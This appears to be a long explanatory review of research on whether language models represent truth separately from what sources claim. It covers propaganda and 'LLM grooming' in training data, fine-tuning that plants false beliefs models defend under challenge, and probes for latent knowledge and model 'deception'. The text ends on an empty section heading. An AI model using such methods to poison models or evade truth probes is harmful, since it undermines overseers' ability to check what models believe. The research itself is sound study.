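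The figure therefore shows that events reported as not having happened tend to appear in the same articles. This is unsurprising, since an article about a cancelled tour, for example, will mention several concerts that did not take place. The pattern is not evidence for or against the idea that false claims cluster.

The hypothesis could still be right. Some websites are much less reliable than others, and Llama 3 8B behaves as we would expect if it had learned this from its training text. But clustering in real text must be weaker than in the four-token sequences, because liars tell the truth most of the time. Suppose 20 per cent of authors are unreliable and give a random wrong answer to half of all questions, while the others are always right, so that 10 per cent of all answers are wrong. Checking one earlier answer then lowers the expected loss in predicting the next by about 0.09 bits.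 If the same 10 per cent came from authors who were always wrong, the reduction would be 0.47 bits.

### Careless errors and one consistent falsehood

In the four-token sequences, each false author tells a different story, whereas propagandists often tell the same one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the two situations by training transformers on mathematics problems that appear with both a correct and an incorrect solution. A solution counts as true if its algebra is correct, which a computer program checked.

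One problem is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which equals 2*x* + 15. In the random condition, the incorrect solution contains an arbitrary slip and might end in 2*x* + 11. In the coherent condition, every incorrect solution to a problem of this type follows the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which gives 2*x* + 5. Correct and incorrect solutions are equally common.

Krestnikov shows that the obvious test, comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, is misleading. Suppose a problem has five equally common wrong answers, and a network matches the frequencies in its training text by giving the correct answer 50 per cent and each wrong one 10 per cent. The correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer, although the wrong answers together are just as probable. Krestnikov instead calculated the correct answer's share of the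 combined probability of the correct answer and all the wrong answers that the program could generate. A network that only matches frequencies scores 50 per cent on this measure.

With random errors in the training text, the correct answer's share was 59.0 per cent in a network of 86 million parameters. It would have been 77.6 per cent if the correct answer had been compared only with the wrong answer that appeared in that text. Smaller networks showed no preference for correct answers on this text, but on a second set of problems the preference appeared from 12 million parameters. Networks of every size did not filter out a single coherent false rule, and the correct share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 per cent to differences in answer length.

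Next-token prediction does not reward even the preference for truth over random errors, since the lowest loss on this text comes from giving the correct answer a probability of exactly 50 per cent. If the network puts nearly all its probability on the answers in the test, giving the correct one 59 per cent raises the loss by about 0.024 bits per answer. The preference is more likely a side effect of how networks learn, since a correct rule applies to every problem while random errors follow no pattern.

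In another set of experiments, with networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were. In one condition, the wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten offsets, determined by the last digit of one of the numbers. The table gives the correct answer's share of the total probability. Krestnikov counted the same set of possible wrong answers in every row except the one for the coherent rule, which gives only one wrong answer per problem.

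| False answers in the training text | Correct share, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.9% |
| Offset that depends on all the numbers and that the network never learned | 54.8% |
| One coherent rule | 49.9% |
| Offset that depends on one digit | 43.4% |
| None | 97.2% |

The correct share fell below 50 per cent when the network could partly learn to predict the error. The network gave roughly 43 per cent to the correct answer, 24 per cent to the false answer that the digit selected and 33 per cent to other wrong answers, so the drop doesn't show that it had adopted the false system. Krestnikov says the low correct share may only reflect less confidence in the correct answer.

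The current version of the paper withdraws three claims from the first version. The first was that networks prefer truth more strongly when the false system takes more space to describe. In the two experiments meant to show this, scores rose in comparisons between pairs of answers, but the correct answer's share of the total stayed flat or fell. Krestnikov also no longer claims that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, or that the preference for truth appears at every size. Despite the paper's title, compression is now a motivation, not a measured mechanism.

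A single false rule of a different construction was an exception, and left the correct answer with 55.6 to 63.0 per cent. Krestnikov does not know which properties of a rule determine whether a network filters it out.

The random errors resemble the mistakes of careless authors, which don't agree with one another. When the training text had four random errors for each correct solution, the network gave the correct answer 36 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent it would have given by matching the frequencies in the text. The coherent false rule resembles propaganda in which every outlet tells the same story. When 60 per cent of solutions followed the false rule, the network favoured the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs. When 80 per cent followed it, the network favoured the false answer in 90 per cent of pairs.

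The comparison with propaganda is limited because propaganda about a real subject appears alongside other text that depends on the facts. For example, a model that stored Sydney as Australia's capital would predict news from Canberra less well. Krestnikov's basic training text contains no comparable evidence, such as an account of a bridge that didn't fit because its builders used the false rule. Adding chained verification raised the correct answer's score in paired comparisons with coherent errors, but Krestnikov did not measure the correct answer's share for that variant.

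A network that splits its probability evenly may still represent the two systems separately, as the arithmetic network did. Krestnikov tested which answer the network favours, whereas the claim about liars concerns what it represents. But the results do undermine the hope that a network would mark one of two consistent systems as the truth just because it is true.

### Authors who know better

None of these four experiments includes an author who knows the truth and deliberately writes something else, and from-scratch experiments that do are hard to find. Krestnikov's multiplication errors come closest, because the false answer is the true product plus an offset, just as a company might inflate its real sales by a fixed percentage. A network could compute the product and then add the offset. Krestnikov measured only the probabilities of the answers, so nobody knows whether the network did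 this.

An experiment with real liars would have to vary W, B and I separately. Suppose each invented car has a wear figure from 1 to 512. A seller measures it and gets the right figure nine times in ten and a random wrong figure the rest of the time. Honest sellers publish what they measured, and lying sellers publish the figure just below it. The training text for each car would contain, in order, a garage report that the seller never reads, based on the true figure; a private note based on the seller's measurement; the advertisement; and a report of the buyer's measurement, which is always right.

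A network that had identified a seller as a liar would have these losses, ignoring the few cases at the end of the scale:

| What the network has worked out | Loss on the advertisement | Loss on the buyer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this car | 9 bits | 9 bits |
| The true figure only | 1.37 bits | 0 bits |
| The seller's belief only | 0 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Both | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the one case in ten where the true figure differs from the one the seller believes, the network would need both to predict all the text. The garage report and the note should give several clues to a figure instead of stating it, so that the network couldn't copy it. Researchers could then change the network's internal estimate of one figure at a time. Changing its estimate of the seller's belief should affect only how it predicts the advertisement, and changing its estimate of the true figure should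 affect only how it predicts the buyer's report.

Two more training runs would test the argument about deception. In the first, researchers would remove the buyers' reports. After the garage report and the seller's note, the true figure would no longer affect the text, so an optimal predictor could discard it. If a probe could no longer find the true figure at the advertisement, the objector would be right that predicting liars needs only their beliefs. In the second, all the sellers would be honest. If the network still represented the true figure just as well, the pressure to represent it would come from the buyers' reports, not the lies.

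A last group of sellers, whose gauges always read one step too low and who publish the reading in good faith, would separate lying from error. Their advertisements would match those of the lying sellers, but their private notes would not. If the text included enough earlier sales to identify each seller, researchers could check whether the network's activations at the advertisement, before any note for that car appears, distinguish a seller with a bad gauge from a liar.

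## What large models take from propaganda and unreliable sources

Large models train on text by millions of authors, and nobody marks which of them were lying. If predicting persuasive text taught a model the facts behind it, the model should discount what unreliable sources claim. A base model might still repeat those claims when continuing a defence ministry's press release about a war, since it should write what the ministry would. But the discounting should show in what the model stores about the war, and in its answers when nothing in the context prompts it to write as the ministry.

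A model that repeats a false claim may have stored it as a fact, or it may be imitating a source while its activations still distinguish the claim from true ones. Its answers to direct questions can't show which of these is happening. Researchers can learn more by probing the activations or by removing the reason to imitate, but most studies of propaganda have done neither. To remove the reason to imitate, researchers could, for example, argue with the model or give it a task where the claim matters only indirectly.

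### State media in the training text

The Chinese state scripts or coordinates much of what the country's newspapers publish. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched state-coordinated media, roughly 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

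Researchers continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an openly available model, on state-coordinated media to find out how such text affects a model. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. The change carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

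The evidence about commercial models is less direct, because their developers don't publish the training data. Nine annotators compared answers in Chinese and English to the same political questions, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom, though this is only a correlation.

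All these results measure how favourable the models' answers are, not whether they are false. A favourable answer can consist entirely of true statements, like the palterer's advertisement. A predictor that tracks its authors would also answer differently in different languages, since censorship affects people who write about Beijing in Chinese more than people who write about it in English. The effect of the extra pretraining is harder to explain as imitation of Chinese writers, because the answers changed in other languages too. But nobody checked whether Llama's activations still separated the government's claims from the facts.

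State media make up a small part of most training text. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, another public collection. Their definition covers independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets under editorial control. In 2025, state media supplied 0.19 per cent of English pages. Controlled outlets supplied 93 per cent of those pages, up from 39 per cent in 2013, and the last jump came mainly from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. State media's share is much larger in languages with little web text. They supplied 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages, mostly from controlled outlets.

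*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training data for a multilingual European model. It argues that on some topics Russian web pages tend to give one state-endorsed view because the law suppresses the alternatives. That uniform view resembles Krestnikov's coherent false rule, which small networks did not filter out.

However, exposure to a country's language does not determine a model's answers. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open models that developers had adapted from the same base model for different language communities. They asked each model in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten contested wartime narratives, including denials of the atrocities at Bucha. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Four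 models are too few to show why, but the later training may have mattered more than the language of the training text.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* cites an estimate that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one of the sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, suspect that the network publishes for machines. They call this tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

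In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55 per cent of their answers, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no real response in the rest (infoDOCKET, 2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that this is evidence of grooming. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. According to an article by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references to data voids, subjects that reliable outlets have hardly covered, so that a search finds little except the disinformation.

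The audits are small and used different questions and chatbots, so the gap between 33 and 5 per cent doesn't show that either is wrong. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was already spreading, some of which reliable outlets may have ignored. Neither audit can show that the network changed what a model learned in training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page it has just retrieved. Nor can they show what the chatbots represent. But the idea of a data void fits the earlier argument, because a void contains almost no text that depends on the hidden fact.

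### Weighing a source while reading it

When a chatbot searches the web, the source and its claim are both in the prompt, so the model could discount the claim as it answers. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li, Haider and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media. The models' answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles came from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners.

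For a multiple-choice question, we can calculate how far a source should move an answer. Suppose there are four options, and a source picks the right one with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. When the source names an option, the odds that this option is right should change by a factor of

3*r* / (1 − *r*).

With four options, a source that is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds of the option it picks by 27. One that is right 25 per cent of the time does no better than guessing, so the odds stay the same. One that is right 5 per cent of the time should cut the odds to about a sixth of what they were, and one that is never right rules out the option it picks.

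In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the openly available models Gemma and Qwen did not follow this rule. Both moved substantially towards a hinted answer when the prompt described the source as right 25 per cent of the time, and even 0 per cent. They moved more when the stated accuracy was 1 per cent than when it was 5 per cent.

Models differ in how much a source's stated reliability affects whether they follow it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attached wrong answers to sources with a stated reliability. A Gemma model followed 1.3 per cent of them when the stated reliability was 20 per cent and 58.6 per cent when it was 90 per cent. For Claude, the figures were 2.6 and 20.3 per cent, while Qwen3-32B followed sources of low and high stated reliability at similar rates. Following a source described as 90 per cent reliable is often reasonable, so the high rates do not necessarily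 reflect poor judgement.

Telling a model to ignore a source doesn't always work. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one reliable source and one from Reddit, and told them to summarise without using the unreliable one. The Reddit text influenced between 57 and 87 per cent of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3, as judged by another model.

In the 2021 paper that introduced TruthfulQA, the question set that Joshi and colleagues later used, larger models repeated common misconceptions more often than smaller ones. Training on log loss could produce this result, because a model that predicts human text better also better predicts the falsehoods that many people write. Since then, developers have trained models much more heavily to answer as assistants, and the pattern has changed. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), bigger and newer models were better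 at telling true claims from false ones and at defending correct answers.

The models were no better at using the reliability of a source. How far they changed their answers correlated at only 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When they first had to rate each source, the changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but 0.089 with the outside measure of reliability. So they used their ratings to some extent, but the ratings were poor.

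That evidence comes from models' answers. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) instead looks inside vision-language models and reports credibility priors for news outlets that researchers can locate and that affect the models' output. The study covers eight outlets and compares the priors with ratings from one contested service, Media Bias/Fact Check. A stored reputation for an outlet is also different from a record of which of its claims are false.

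### Learning which sources to use

The experiments above test whether a model applies what it has learned about sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether learning about a source changes what a model learns from that source's later text.

They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, or trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of text. Some documents defined an alias, and each definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Other documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (queen). Definitions with the first tag always agreed with these answers, and definitions with the second never did. Because the definitions and the questions were in separate documents, the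 model could learn the difference between the tags only by connecting them.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other, and included no questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model's answers followed the definitions with the reliable tag more often. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

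The tag could also outweigh the evidence. In one variant, each tag was accurate only 95 per cent of the time, so the training text sometimes paired a false definition with the reliable tag and a true one with the unreliable tag. The model absorbed the false definition more than the true one, even though questions and answers in the same text contradicted the false one.

One result doesn't fit this pattern, because definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model may have mostly learned to ignore definitions with the unreliable tag, but the researchers don't have an explanation. When they trained the model on all the documents together instead of in two stages, the reliable tag worked better than the new one.

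The researchers used a probe to try to identify, from the model's activations as it answered a question about an alias, which tag had come with the definition. With the word order of the main experiment, they couldn't. The model therefore probably doesn't discount a claim by storing a record that it came from a bad source and checking that record before answering. Instead, the tag seems to affect how the claim enters the model's parameters, so the model may hold a liar's claim only weakly, without representing it as false.

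These texts were artificial, and the unreliable source in them was always wrong and always identified itself. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test on real training data.

### Planted falsehoods

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used text much closer to real documents. They chose 24 false claims of four kinds: events dated after the model's training data ended, plausible earlier events, subtle technical errors and obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, already trained as an assistant, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried asserting the claims in a prompt and editing the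 model's parameters directly.

One planted claim was that bakers cook cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked for an oven control program, safety rules for bakery kitchens and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, none of which requires a statement about cakes. Models trained on the documents usually applied the planted claims in such tasks. They also kept most of the claims when the researchers told them that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, or when a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Models that had the claim only in a prompt often gave it up. Asking a reasoning model to think longer made almost no difference.

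This is better evidence than the answer to a direct question, because a model that only imitated the documents would be unlikely to defend them in an argument. It suggests that the model had stored the claim much as it stores facts. Obvious falsehoods were the exception. For example, a model might use the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem and then identify it as false in a text it had to criticise.

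The apparent authority of the documents hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite real institutions, invented ones or none, and models learned the claims equally well. They also put a notice at the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer notice listed the exact false statements. Both notices weakened models' belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on their belief in the plausible claims, although the models easily recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked.

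This result may not contradict the experiment with tags, because the two gave a model different things to predict. The tagged definitions came with questions whose answers showed which source was unreliable. Each planted claim came with thousands of documents that agreed with one another and web pages that were mostly unrelated to it. Storing the claim helps a model predict the next sentence of a document that assumes it, while a notice that the document is false doesn't. The original training had included far more text that conflicts with a false law of gravity than with a false claim about a golfer's decision in 2022, which may be why the notices weakened only the obvious falsehoods.

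Slocum and colleagues found one change that kept the model from adopting the false claims. They trained it on chats that opened with an instruction to pretend that a false account was true. When they tested it without the instruction, it didn't give the false answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents didn't fully prevent them. The researchers suspect that the chat training affected a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary answers alone. A model can therefore learn to produce a falsehood without adopting it, but here it needed an explicit cue that it was playing a part, which people who lie on the web don't provide.

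*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to accept whatever was stated in a block at the start of a document, using 200 to 500 documents per claim. Claims stated this way held up better than claims in an ordinary prompt, but they didn't survive repeated push-back as well as claims that other models had learned from 10,000 documents each.

To study what the models represent, Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on true and false general-knowledge statements and applied them to the planted claims. The probes classified most of these claims as true and the correct versions as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods. They gave the same result for the prompted models, even though those models often dropped the claim when challenged. A standard truth probe can apparently detect that a claim counts as true in the current context, but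 not whether the model would keep it elsewhere.

For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unplanted facts. They trained linear probes on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes could tell most planted falsehoods from true statements, but not any of those about events after the training data ended, or three of the five about plausible earlier events.

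Where the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than falsehood. Including true planted claims reduced the risk that they were only recognising synthetic text. But the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and one probe relied partly on features related to hypothetical situations and to how normal a statement was. Still, this experiment comes closest to separating what a model outputs from what it represents. When a falsehood was plausible and little other text contradicted it, the experiment found no sign that the model also represented the truth.

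Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned the planted claims at least as well as the smaller ones.

### Does more bad text make a concept clearer?

Developers often filter harmful text out of training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether leaving some in might help a model represent what makes that text harmful, using toxic language as the test case. They trained versions of Olmo-1B from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, with 4chan making up between 0 and 25 per cent of the training data.

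Probes for toxicity were more accurate on the model with 25 per cent than on the model with none. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but probes on more of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were very accurate. The researchers then tried to remove the toxicity by steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' text on a scale from 0 to 100.

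| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41 | 36 | 28 | 20 |
| 10 per cent from 4chan | 50 | 16 | 8 | 3 |

The model trained on 4chan wrote more toxic text by default but much less after steering. Weak steering raised its loss on ordinary text only from 2.62 to 2.65, while strong steering raised it to 3.23. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the training data.

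Li, Chen and colleagues found a possible reason in a small network trained on artificial sequences. When a network has more features to represent than dimensions, the features' directions have to overlap. As the researchers gave the network more data about one rare feature, that feature's direction overlapped less with the others.

The same might hold for deception, but Li, Chen and colleagues tested only toxicity and left other features to later work. The experiments with state media and planted claims don't answer the question, because they add misleading text after a model's main training. In the closest result, from Ravfogel and colleagues' work with four-token sequences, a truth direction formed sooner when false sequences were more common.

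Toxicity is also an easier concept than deception, because lies are often harder to spot from the wording than slurs are. A fair test would add different amounts of deceptive advertising to training data that also includes accurate descriptions of the same products. Each model would be compared with one trained on the same amount of honest advertising. The probe would then have to classify individual claims about those products, not just identify dishonest advertisers.

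## Whether models store facts apart from what a speaker believes

Even if a probe separated true advertising claims from false ones, it could be detecting what informed people believe rather than the model's estimate of the facts. Some methods for looking inside models support stronger conclusions than others.

### What a probe can show

A transformer processes text in layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them. This list is the activation. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

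p = σ(w · x + b).

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers usually fit w and b to statements that people have labelled, then test the probe on new statements.

If any classifier can tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, the activations contain information about truth. This is weak evidence that the model itself represents truth, because a powerful enough classifier could learn the subject and work out the answer from the words. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so its success is stronger evidence.

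Suppose one number in an activation is 1 if the seller says the gearbox works, and another is 1 if the garage invoice shows that it works. Each is 0 otherwise. The seller's claim fits the invoice when the numbers match, as (1, 1) or (0, 0). A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, and no choice of weights gives both matching pairs a higher sum than (1, 0) and (0, 1). The probe can therefore detect a mismatch only if the model has already compared the two numbers and stored the result.

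The model may still not use that result. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, point out that neither a probe's success nor its failure shows whether the model uses a feature. To test for use, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether its output changes as they predicted. They can copy in an activation from a different text (patching) or shift activations along the direction given by a probe's weights (steering).

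Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that researchers have labeled the direction correctly. If a model judges statements by whether most people would agree with them, steering along the direction that represents agreement will make it call false statements true.

### Truth directions and a causal test

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter LLaMA-2 models. They used simple statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger and what Spanish words mean.

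They also included negated statements to rule out the possibility that a probe only detects how probable a sentence is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.63.

To find where the models might store a statement's truth, Marks and Tegmark gave them a prompt ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and a request to label it true or false. They then patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. The label changed when they patched the city's name, the end of the sentence, or the final position, where the model answers. Activations at the end of the sentence probably summarise the whole statement,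 so they trained their probes there.

In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified over 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. The two kinds of statement share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have used something more general than the topic. This generality depended on model size, since the largest model separated true from false in a common direction for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, while the 13-billion-parameter model used opposite directions.

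For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the model's activations on false translations and subtracted it from those on true ones. Their score is the fraction of the gap between true and false statements that this closes. Suppose the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE" averages −0.8 on false statements and 0.8 on true ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.56, the score is (0.56 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.85. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the average for false statements rises to match the average for true ones.

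| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities, difference in averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a probe, classified translations about as accurately as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. But the difference in averages had a much larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter model's answers, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe finds.

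Marks and Tegmark derived the direction in the bottom row from non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It was poor at classifying true and false statements in general, yet it closed 70 per cent of the gap in one test. They couldn't fully explain this, though truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the translations they used. The evidence for a truth direction is therefore its margin over the bottom row, which is less impressive than 0.85 on its own.

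These experiments show that the models represent something more than the probability of a sentence, but not whether it is truth or informed opinion. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they list "statements which educated people believe" among the ideas that their data can't separate from truth. A belief-only predictor with a good representation of what educated people think could produce every number in the table.

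### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the paper that Burns's December 2022 post accompanied, proposed a way to find a truth direction without any labels. The researchers wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activation for each version. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the answer word.

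The method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, trains a linear probe to assign a probability of being true to each version, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". It minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since otherwise a probe could output 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The probe's output for a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", so the researchers scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

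CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 per cent after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent.

Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. A good predictor of an unreliable author should continue with more wrong answers. Most of the models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, which had been further trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA's activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

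UnifiedQA's activations therefore still carried the right answers when its output had become less reliable, much as Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic network computed the true answer even when it was predicting an untruthful author. This result supports the claim that a model represents more than the words the author will write next, though only one of the models showed the effect clearly. But the right answers were also ones that a competent reader would give. Some of the datasets tested whether a review was positive, which is a question about the reviewer's attitude. A belief-only predictor could therefore pass this test by representing a competent reader's answers separately from an unreliable author's.

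### When a probe and an answer disagree

Such gaps may not mean that a model "knows" the truth and outputs something else. Liu and colleagues tested that interpretation on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with three sets of factual questions. Probes trained on labelled examples were more accurate than GPT-J's own answers on all three sets, by 0.7, 4.5 and 20.6 percentage points.

But a probe can outscore the model without confidently contradicting it. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 95 per cent and the probe gives the right one 55 per cent, the probe is scored as correct although it is almost guessing. Liu and colleagues call this confabulation. They reserve "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confident in the right answer and the model is confident in a wrong one, without implying that the model intends anything.

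Most disagreements were not of this confident kind. The probes were better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Probes and answers also did well on different questions, and a weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases. Only one dataset had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it.

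The probes also had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two datasets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

These models are small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per dataset. Still, a difference between a probe's output and the model's answer doesn't by itself show that the model is storing a fact and suppressing it.

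### The probes that found Alice's opinion

CCS assumes that few properties in a model other than truth behave consistently under negation. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that many others do, and Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this for the CCS loss.

Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with a value of 1 or 0. A probe that assigns h to the "Yes" version and 1 − h to the "No" version has a loss of

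[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because the first bracket cancels and either h or 1 − h is always 0. This is the lowest possible loss. With 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort them into two groups, and each has a probe that scores perfectly. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be transformed into one with the same loss that sorts the questions in any way we choose.

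The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can't express every sorting, and truth might be the easiest one to find. The experiments tested whether training finds truth more easily than the other sortings.

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of film-review prompts and ran them through Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The methods without labels could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones and scored 50 per cent. Simple clustering of the activations separated the prompts by the random word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

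Farquhar and colleagues next replaced the random word with the opinion of a character named Alice. The prompt called her an expert whose answers everyone copied, gave her verdict on the review, which was again random, and asked for another opinion. The methods without labels predicted Alice's verdict and not the sentiment of the review. They note that the probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matched the one in the answer, rather than tracking her opinion.

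That explanation doesn't work for the last version, in which the prompt never gave Alice's answer to the question. The task was to choose which of two topics fitted a text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company. She always got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on the other texts. Other methods that don't use labels were still accurate.

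In this experiment, Alice deliberately gives wrong answers about companies. The probes that followed her were therefore predicting what she would say rather than what she presumably believed. For a method meant to detect lies, that is a worse failure than confusing truth with belief.

In this experiment, Chinchilla seems to have represented both the correct topic and Alice's answer. A plot of its activations had four clusters, which a probe could divide by either one, and labelled probes worked well in all the experiments. The methods without labels had no principled way to choose between the two. Burns had hoped there would be only a few truth-like features to check, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

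CCS's predictions were also similar to those of principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. This suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little and that both methods mostly found whatever was most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping similar pairs of activations and normalising each group separately to reduce the influence of distracting features.

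### Stress tests in 2026

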